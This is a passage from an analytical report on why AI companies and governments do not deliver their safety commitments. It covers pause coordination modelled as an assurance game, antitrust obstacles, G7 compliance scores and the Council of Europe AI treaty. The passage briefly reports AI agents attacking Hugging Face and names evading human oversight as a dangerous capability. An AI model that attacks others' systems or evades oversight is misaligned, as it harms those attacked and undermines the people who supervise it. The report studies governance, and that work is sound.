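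King and Lenox considered similar mechanisms for Responsible Care, including embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new norms and shared advice, and found no sign that these made members cut emissions faster. One plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's policy tied a specific standard to particular models and put an official in charge of meeting it, while a chemical company could choose its own target. If so, the same commitment may have strong effects or none, depending on whether the company gives somebody the job of carrying it out.

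### Telling bad faith from weak authority

A missed commitment looks the same from outside whether the leaders never meant to keep it or could not get their company to act. The table lists evidence that would help tell the two cases apart.

| Evidence | Suggests bad faith | Suggests weak internal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Plans at the time of signing | Leaders privately expected to change nothing | Leaders approved the work but gave nobody a budget or the power to delay a release |
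| Refused requests | The leaders who approved the promise refused to fund it | Managers with no part in the promise refused, or the request never reached the leaders |
| Reaction to a known failure | Leaders concealed it or kept repeating the promise | Leaders disclosed it and changed the procedure |
| More staff or authority for the safety team | Little changes | Performance improves |

None of these signs is conclusive. Leaders may sign in good faith and refuse the money a year later because the business has changed. That case is closer to the problem of competition than to either column. The reported refusals under OpenAI's computing pledge are also inconclusive, because the public does not know who made them, whether senior leaders had agreed to a schedule, or what those leaders expected when they approved the announcement.

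Most of this evidence is in budgets, messages and minutes that companies do not publish. Investigators could obtain some of it, and the FTC has already subpoenaed documents about safeguards. Embedded evaluators could see more if companies let them follow decisions as well as test models. Before each company signs, summit hosts could ask it to name the person who can hold back a release and state the budget for the promised tests. A company that intended to keep its promise but had not given anyone enough authority to do so would then find this out before signing.

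## Coordination: when willing signatories still do not act

A company can sign a commitment sincerely, give its safety team the authority to delay a release, and still break the commitment because it doubts that the other signatories will keep it. Some companies may prefer to comply as long as everyone else does, and reassurance about the others could help them do so. Reassurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do.

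### The assurance game

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose several companies have agreed to pause training dangerous models. The table shows the payoff to each company.

| | All the others comply | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 4 | 0 |
| Company does not comply | 3 | 3 |

Breaking the agreement is the safe choice, because a company that does so gets 3 whatever the others do. A company that complies gets 4 if all the others comply and nothing if any of them doesn't. So the companies will all comply if they all expect the pause to hold, but they will all break it if they expect it to fail, because a company that paused alone would get nothing.

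Let n be the number of companies and q the probability, in one company's view, that any particular one of the others will comply. If the others decide independently, they all comply with probability q^(n − 1), and complying is worth 4 × q^(n − 1) on average. This is at least as good as the safe 3 when

q^(n − 1) ≥ 0.75

With two companies, each has to be 75% sure that the other will comply before it complies itself. With six, the number that signed the White House Accord, each has to be about 94% sure of every other company, and with the twenty Seoul signatories, about 98.5%. A company that is 90% sure of each of five others is only 59% sure that all five will comply. It would expect about 2.4 from complying, less than the 3 it would get from carrying on, so it carries on. All six companies might reason this way and end up with 3 each, although they would all have preferred the pause.

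The decisions may not be independent, which would make the problem easier. If the other five all base their decisions on the same government announcement, they will probably all comply or all refuse, and being 75% sure that the group will comply is enough.

Changing the payoffs can also help. An agreement might let a company resume work as soon as it finds that a rival has not paused. Complying alone would then set the company back by only a few days, and the payoff for doing so would be 2 instead of 0. The company would need to be only 50% sure that all the others will comply, or 87% sure of each one in a group of six. A frightening incident could have the same effect by making it less attractive to carry on. If the payoff for carrying on drops from 3 to 2, the required confidence again falls to 50%.

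### Common knowledge

A company that believes its rivals are willing to pause development may still not pause, because the rivals also have to decide whether to trust it. Suppose companies A and B would each pause if they were at least 75% sure that the other would. A thinks there is a 90% chance that B is willing to pause on these terms, and an 80% chance that a willing B would trust A enough to do so. A therefore puts the chance that B pauses at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and does not pause. If B reasons the same way, neither pauses, although both are willing and each correctly thinks that the other probably is too.

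A and B lack common knowledge of each other's willingness. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Public announcements are a good way to create common knowledge. If A and B declare on the same stage that each will pause if the other does, A no longer has to guess whether B knows that A is willing.

A signing ceremony creates some of the common knowledge that coordination requires. After 29 September 2026 it was common knowledge that six companies had signed the Accord, but not that all six intended to change anything, because signing required little of them and everyone knew it. The Accord's loose wording also left them without a shared understanding of what compliance involved. And each company needs to know what its rivals are doing months later, when it has a finished model to release, but their signatures show only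 what they were willing to say on the day they signed.

Past failures are common knowledge too. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published frameworks, so a company judging by that record would give each of the others a 60% chance of complying, which is too low even for an agreement between two companies. The leading developers had a better record, but publishing a framework is easy, so a rival can infer little from it about whether they would accept a long pause.

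### The missing terms of a joint pause

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support was heavily conditional. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and no company committed to going first. The proposals also didn't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would settle disputes.

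A company in an assurance game would set conditions like these. A company that did not want to pause but wanted to look responsible would also set them, because it may never have to keep a promise that depends on American and Chinese developers stopping together.

Even a willing company has reasons to wait when these terms are missing. Without an agreed trigger, companies stop at different times, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. Neither company was obliged to stop when the other did.

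When a pause has no agreed end, each company has to worry that its rivals will restart first, and a rumour may lead it to restart early. A competitor that had stopped when OpenAI did in September would still not have known in early December whether OpenAI had restarted.

The parties also need someone to settle disagreements about evidence. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold, even though Anthropic had invited METR in. Two competitors would each have a commercial reason to find the other's model dangerous and their own safe.

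Someone also has to receive notices, call the signatories together and pass on evaluators' findings, but the AI summits have moved from host to host without a standing secretariat. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, five months after the New Delhi summit, no office was responsible for asking the other signatories what they would do.

Developers outside the agreement can create a different obstacle by changing the payoffs. Suppose a capable outsider would use a joint pause to catch up, reducing the pause's value to each signatory from 4 to 2.5. Carrying on is still worth 3, so no signatory would pause even if it were certain that all the others would. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and all six companies that signed the Accord are American.

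### The attempt at joint restraint in 2026

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The letter didn't commit their employers, but it let each company know that senior people at its rivals shared the worry.

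On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training altogether. His plan had three steps:

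- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of the others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's argument for coordination closely follows the assurance game. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide that time without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. If he is right, each company would rather they all slow down than all race, and the only risk it faces is slowing down when others don't.

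He also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. The ranking makes sense if countries worry about complying alone. A government that stops its companies from helping to make pathogens loses little if the other side cheats, but one that slows its own research could fall behind.

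Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably within hours, though *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes them as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

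Musk's addition means the industry's leaders agreed on much less than the headlines suggested. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally to build the next one, and Amodei wanted to slow that process. The exchange made it common knowledge that the leaders liked the phrase "pace the frontier", but they had not agreed on a limit or a date.

China's response was hostile. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily as saying that a global framework without China "is not quite global". In the essay, Amodei did intend to approach China, but only in his third step, and he also aimed to preserve the American lead.

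In mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body could provide an arbiter and a permanent staff. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

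That authority is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It works largely because federal law requires most brokers to join, so a broker that dislikes a ruling can't simply leave. A voluntary AI body couldn't stop its members from leaving. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, including measurement standards and a duty to fix the faults that testers find.

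Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. This would give each company direct evidence about the others and would bring in some of the outsiders. It would also let competitors examine each other's unreleased products, the kind of exposure that makes states refuse arms inspections.

By the end of November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. In his second essay he proposed that a qualified agency set capability thresholds, and that regulators be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would supply both a trigger and an arbiter, but according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he suggested no values for the thresholds. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single non-compliant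 company could endanger the public. He also presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't rely on Anthropic to keep them in place.

It is unclear how well the assurance game describes Anthropic. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, even full assurance that others would stop would not persuade Anthropic to stop, although it might still accept a slower pace.

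### The antitrust obstacle

Companies have to talk to reassure each other, but some of that talk is legally risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court could view an agreement to slow development as a pact between competitors to restrict output or innovation.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. Holland & Knight adds that existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. That law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms, and limits damages if the venture has notified the government, but it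 does not legalise an agreement to slow development.

Rivals planning a pause most need to tell each other when they will stop, on what evidence, and when they will start again. A plaintiff trying to prove a conspiracy would look for the same information.

Amodei raised this problem in his September essay. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between companies, or at least make them possible, and asked for a narrow waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work.

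Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying users across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they say most of the coordination happened on 12 September but that it began with the July letter. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they oppose a "shortcut" in which competitors substitute collective restraint for individual accountability.

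The case had not got far by mid-November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

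The plaintiffs have a hard case on the public evidence, because they have to prove an agreement and the executives agreed on so little. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow should help the defence. The suit could still discourage coordination. If a few friendly posts can lead to a class action, company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less to each other, both in public and in private.

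In November four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for roughly the opposite reason. They want a California judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. An order that broad seems unlikely, but it would solve the assurance problem among the five companies by binding them all at once, so none would have to trust the others to stop.

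### Whether the companies need a waiver

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Without an exemption, each company can still pause by itself, publish the conditions under which it would pause again, admit evaluators and lobby for a law. Even the plaintiffs in the September suit accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Antitrust law also did not prevent the Seoul signatories from jointly promising, at a summit hosted by governments, to hold back models that were too dangerous. Antitrust law may explain why rivals have not agreed on a common pace, but little else in the record.

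Critics also suspect that joint rules would protect the companies that write them. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms have raised this concern about the waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that new companies could not afford to comply. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for accepting a burden voluntarily and then asking governments to impose it on competitors, a known way of raising rivals' costs. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic wants to slow a race it is currently winning.

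These critics are right that Anthropic could benefit, but its conduct doesn't show that this is its motive. A company that sincerely wanted to comply, and feared doing so alone, would also ask governments to bind its competitors.

How much the leaders would gain depends on the rule. Suppose the leading company's models are at 100 on some scale, a follower's are at 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. The follower is one year behind. A speed limit that halves everyone's progress would put it two years behind, which helps the leader. A cap at 110 would stop the leader after six months and let the follower catch up a year later. Amodei has proposed both kinds of rule, a waiting period that slows progress and capability thresholds that can block it. He would apply them only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would face them only if it caught up.

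### Where the explanation fits

Mistrust between willing companies could plausibly explain why they have not paused jointly. It fits the conditions companies attach to their support, the complaint in the July letter, and the clauses in Anthropic's policy that depend on what competitors do. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also say that they would stop if everyone else did, since they lose nothing by saying so. Anthropic's willingness to wait 14 days alone while asking for a law that requires 60 to 90 days is consistent with either explanation.

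A conditional pledge would help distinguish companies held back only by mistrust from those that hope to exploit a rival's pause. A company could promise to pause for 30 days, starting only when named rivals had made the same promise and evaluators were in place to confirm the pause. Going first would then carry little risk, so the mistrustful companies should be glad to make this offer, while the others would avoid it. None of the statements of support in 2026 was this specific.

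Treaties often contain a clause of this sort, but it has the known weakness that a few holdouts can keep the whole treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never come into force because some of them have not ratified it. AI companies face a further problem. A promise that depends on competitors making the same promise looks much more like an agreement than anything the executives posted in September, so it might well need the waiver that Amodei requested.

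Mistrust explains very little of why companies break promises they could keep alone at little expense. Publishing a safety framework, or rewarding outsiders who find flaws, costs a company about the same whether or not others do it. Signatories nervous about being the first to publish a framework could have followed once a dozen had appeared, but the number did not rise for the rest of 2025.

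## Why governments do not deliver what they sign

By one measure, governments keep their AI commitments better than companies do, but none of the commitments it covers concerns the dangers of frontier models. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a volunteer network based at the University of Toronto, has scored how fully G7 members carry out their summit promises. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports an average score of 92% for AI, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that what leaders promise at summits "their governments then do back home". Kirton directs the group and wrote the paper for an event that Amazon Web Services helped to organise, but his average is correct.

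### The G7 scores

The group's analysts pick about 20 commitments from each summit and search public sources for what each of the eight members (seven countries and the EU) did about them over the following year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The group also converts the scores to percentages, so that +1 is 100%, 0 is 50% and −1 is zero. If seven members comply fully and one partly, the average is 0.875, or 94%.

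Kirton's average covers one AI commitment from each of four summits. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored three more, which bring the average to 91%.

| Summit | AI commitments made | Commitment scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
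| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Share research results and best practices | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Rally partners around a "human centric" approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Make AI foster inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 48 | Keep funding programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
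| Kananaskis, 2025 | (same 48) | Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

Canada, Germany, Italy and the EU got full marks on the last three commitments. France complied only partly in 2024. Japan complied partly with both 2025 commitments, the United States with the one about small firms, and the UK with the one about energy. The differences are wider across digital policy as a whole. Scott's *G7 France* gives the UK 90%, the EU 88%, Canada 86%, the United States, France and Germany 76%, Japan 71% and Italy 51%.

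The analysts scored only five of the 57 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2024, and several of those five were easy to keep. At Hiroshima, for instance, leaders told their ministers to set up a working process by the end of the year, which they could do with some meetings and a document.

The method also gives more credit for activity than for results. For full marks on the Apulia commitment, a government had to take four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change work or leading a summit on it. A government that took several "weak actions", such as attending meetings and expressing support, could earn a partial score, which the group reports as 50%. The United States got full marks for a period that included the repeal of its main executive order on AI. That may be fair, since the commitment was about equal opportunities at work, but it shows that the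 score has little to do with safety.

The lowest-scoring 2025 commitment, at 31%, was the leaders' agreement to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. No member got full marks, and three got −1. Because leaders had promised to write a common standard, this commitment resembles the work that AI safety requires more closely than any of the AI commitments in the table.

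G7 leaders have also changed what they promise. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the main AI statement at Kananaskis. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes the governance of leading models as mostly absent from the 2025 discussions. A government that has stopped promising to do much about severe risks can therefore do less about them and still keep a high score.

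### The thresholds that ministers planned

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU took on a task much closer to the companies' own commitments. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had already named two: meaningfully helping non-state groups pursue chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Their stated ambition was "developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

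The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would collaborate to "set" them. This sounded firmer than what ministers had signed, which was only a plan to identify thresholds and an ambition to have proposals ready. A government could attend a few meetings, produce nothing and still claim to have kept its commitment. China took part in the discussions but did not join the agreement, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*.

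The Paris summit opened in February 2025 without a set of shared thresholds, and governments are not known to have agreed on one since. The OECD did some work on the issue, asking the public for views on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. This is a weak case of non-compliance if judged by the wording of the statement, but a clear one if judged by what the British government told the public.

The missing thresholds also made the companies' promises less demanding. Companies had agreed to align their own thresholds with relevant international agreements, but with no such agreement in place, each company had only its own judgement to follow.

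Governments did better with another task in the same statement. The ministers looked forward to the final version of an independent scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which was also due before the Paris summit and came out in January 2025. The two tasks had many of the same backers, but the report had a chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat in the UK's institute, and its authors could record where experts disagreed. Nobody was responsible for producing the thresholds, and governments would have had to agree on a single answer that might stop one of their own companies from releasing a model.

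### The network of institutes

In the AI Seoul Summit declaration (2024), leaders also supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models and study how to test them. They said they would try to build networks between these institutes. At the time, only the United States, the UK, Japan and Singapore had one.

Six months later, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission had joined the first four. Germany and Italy, which had supported the plan in Seoul, were not members, although the Commission represents the whole EU. The US Commerce Department announced that governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. This research is useful,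 but its subject was not one of the severe risks that ministers had named.

This is one of the better examples of governments quickly doing what they signed, but what the network now does is less clear. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as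 name.

The members have kept working under the new name. They met again in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In 2026 the G7's digital ministers said France would start discussions with the network's members, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

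Critics could easily read too much into the name, since anyone setting a threshold first needs a reliable way to measure whether a model has reached it. Ministers at Seoul had planned for institutes to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, and the best-practice document appears to deliver roughly that, though late. It doesn't settle what should happen after a bad result. Ten institutes can agree on how to test a model's knowledge of pathogens even if none of their governments has decided which score should block a release.

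### One binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers only some of the concerns about frontier models. But it is a useful case because anyone can see how far each government has got with a treaty.

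By October 2026, 21 parties had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The Council of Europe dates the ratification to 15 May 2026, 20 months after the EU signed. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Nine states, including the UK, Norway and the United States, signed on the same day as the EU and had not ratified the treaty more than two years later.

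These states have not broken the treaty. A state that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out its duties. Some delay is also normal. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and planned to analyse the treaty and then bring national law into line with it, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk (*Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*).

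The EU, by contrast, already had its AI Act when it ratified the convention, and it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that law. The only party to ratify so far therefore seems to have had little left to change, which fits the suspicion that governments most readily accept what they already do.

Even if more countries ratified the treaty, frontier developers would not necessarily come under common rules, because each party can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". North Macedonia's justice minister praised this kind of flexibility because it lets states fit the treaty to their own legal systems. The flexibility probably also helped win signatures, as loose wording did at Seoul.

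### Winning consent at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam published *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, which explains how a government can fail to carry out an agreement that its leader sincerely wanted. A leader who negotiates abroad is playing two games at once, because the leader has to bargain with other governments and also win consent at home from the legislature, ministries, industries and voters. Putnam called the range of agreements that would gain this consent the leader's win-set. Two leaders can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

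Suppose two governments negotiate over how long developers must test a model before release. Country A's legislature will accept at most 30 days and country B's will accept no fewer than 20, so the leaders agree on 25. If an election then gives A a legislature that will accept no more than 15, A's leader cannot deliver the 25 days, and no other figure would satisfy both legislatures. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from a leader's deliberate decision to break an agreement.

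Outsiders struggle to tell a leader who never meant to comply from one who was blocked at home, because both can blame the legislature. Even a sincere leader has a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, since a negotiator who says "my parliament will never accept more than 20 days" may get a better deal.

The theory fits the Council of Europe treaty reasonably well. In the EU, the Commission's negotiators needed the European Parliament's consent. Parliament gave it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, President Biden's administration signed the convention two months before an election that his party lost. A formal treaty normally needs two-thirds of the Senate's votes, which even a president who favoured the convention could easily fail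 to win.

But the theory fits less well than it first appears to. No legislature is known to have rejected the convention, so most of the other signatories have probably not got round to ratifying it or do not consider it urgent. The Seoul thresholds never needed a vote anywhere, so a win-set can explain the failure to deliver them only if ministries or industry opposed them informally, and there is little public evidence of who opposed what.

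Putnam also thought that international agreements could help leaders at home. His main example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some officials in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped them win the argument. A safety institute's staff could similarly use a declaration to defend their budget when a finance ministry reviews it.

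### Changes of government

Elections can remove both the people who made a promise and the people who have to approve it. Both hosts of the Seoul summit lost their leaders before the Paris deadline. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an election on the day ministers issued their statement and lost it six weeks later. South Korea's parliament impeached its president in December 2024. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

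The change of administration in Washington mattered most. On his first day Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. His administration also cancelled requirements for AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to KSL. In December 2025 he signed another order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. The United States had resolved at Bletchley to build risk-based policies, and its representatives had recognised at Seoul a duty to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models. The repeal removed much of what the country had done to follow through on either statement.

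Biden had put these rules in an executive order, which any successor can revoke in a day. A law would have lasted longer, but Congress would have had to pass it. A leader who can get few commitments approved at home may therefore choose a form of action that doesn't need the legislature's approval, and the next government may then undo it.

The United States and the UK also refused to sign the Paris statement, which the EU, the African Union and 62 countries accepted, according to Kirton. This was a change of policy but not a failure to deliver, because neither government had promised to sign. They gave different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security. It is arguably more honest for a government to decline a text it does not intend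 to follow than to sign it, and declining gives other governments better information about its intentions.

Changes of government explain less outside the United States. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, but the new government kept the country's AI safety institute and later became coordinator of the international network of such institutes. President Macron was in office when France joined the Seoul statement and when it hosted the Paris summit, and he had more influence than anyone over whether risk thresholds were on the Paris agenda.

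The G7 compliance scores also give no support to the idea that a change of leader is the main reason governments fail to deliver, though the comparison is rough because the analysts scored different promises in each year. The United States, which changed presidents, fell from 98% across all subjects for the 2023 summit (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024, *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*) to 73% for the 2025 summit. France fell by the same 25 points under the same president, while the UK fell only from 95% to 90% under a new government.

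### Money and staff

Governments that want to check frontier models need people who understand them, and their initial funding for this work varied widely. The UK put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own. These sums cover different periods and budgets have since changed, so they show only the rough scale.

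Canada's sum comes to C$10 million a year. If a specialist costs C$200,000 a year, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $200 million a year on evaluation work, 20 times what Congress gave the American institute for its first year.

A shortage of this kind can explain why some institutes test few models, or why a network depends heavily on one or two members, but not why the thresholds are missing. The UK had the best-funded institute of the three and co-hosted the summit where ministers made the plan. A small team could have written a proposal for discussion in some months, and governments could find such a team when they wanted one, as they did for the scientific report.

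### Governments that both promote and police

Governments also hope to profit from the companies they are supposed to restrain. The UK's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers court AI investment. In the United States, Trump has called AI and data centres a "Golden Goose" and warned voters not to kill it. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the companies are getting only "grace from this government".

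Most ministries have to balance several aims, and a safety rule that ignored growth altogether could also do harm. Safety is most likely to be neglected when the same officials are responsible for both growth and safety but can measure only growth. A minister can announce a new data centre and its jobs, but if a safety rule prevents an accident, nobody knows that the accident would have happened.

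The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. Separation doesn't guarantee strict rules, but it means that the officials responsible for safety don't also have to meet targets for the industry's growth.

The record only partly supports this conflict as the main cause. It would explain why governments with large AI companies do worst, but not why others also fail to deliver. The United States, which has the most to lose from restraint, has reversed more of its policy than any other signatory discussed here. It is also under pressure from the race with China, which American officials cite as a reason not to regulate. But Iceland, San Marino and Moldova, which host no frontier developer, had not ratified the Council of Europe's treaty either.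 Low priority and small civil services are more plausible explanations for countries like these.

### Delay in domestic law

Two well-known delays differ from the case of the Seoul thresholds because the governments made those promises to their own citizens, not to each other.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the date Kirton gives for it, and it became law in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months.

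The Commission said the postponement was needed because the technical standards companies need were not ready, which is a problem of capacity. Industry and several governments had also pushed for lighter rules, which looks more like a conflict of roles. Changes of leader played little part, since Ursula von der Leyen has headed the Commission throughout. The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models that support the EU's code of practice, so companies that signed the code have the same obligations as before.

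Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive one. More than two years after the manifesto, voters can reasonably call the promise broken, or at least very late. Other countries cannot make the same complaint, because the UK can cite its AI safety institute as one of the policies it promised at Bletchley.

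These delays still affect the signed commitments indirectly. When governments postpone the laws, stopgaps such as the 2023 White House commitments remain in use longer than their drafters expected and serve a purpose nobody designed them for.

### What declarations can achieve

Diplomats can fairly respond to most of these criticisms that a summit declaration has a different purpose from a contract. It sets priorities for officials, gives them a reason to meet, and helps governments that are ready to act find each other. On this view, the Bletchley Declaration succeeded if it led governments to set up institutes and test models, even though it imposed no precise duties.

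There is good evidence for part of this defence. Four countries had institutes in May 2024, and the network had ten members by November. The British and American institutes tested models before release, and the scientific report appeared on time. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the signed text can hardly have caused the UK to set up its taskforce months before Bletchley or the United States to announce its institute at the summit itself. The text is more likely to have influenced countries such as Canada and South Korea, which had no institute when they signed at Seoul but had joined the network six months later.

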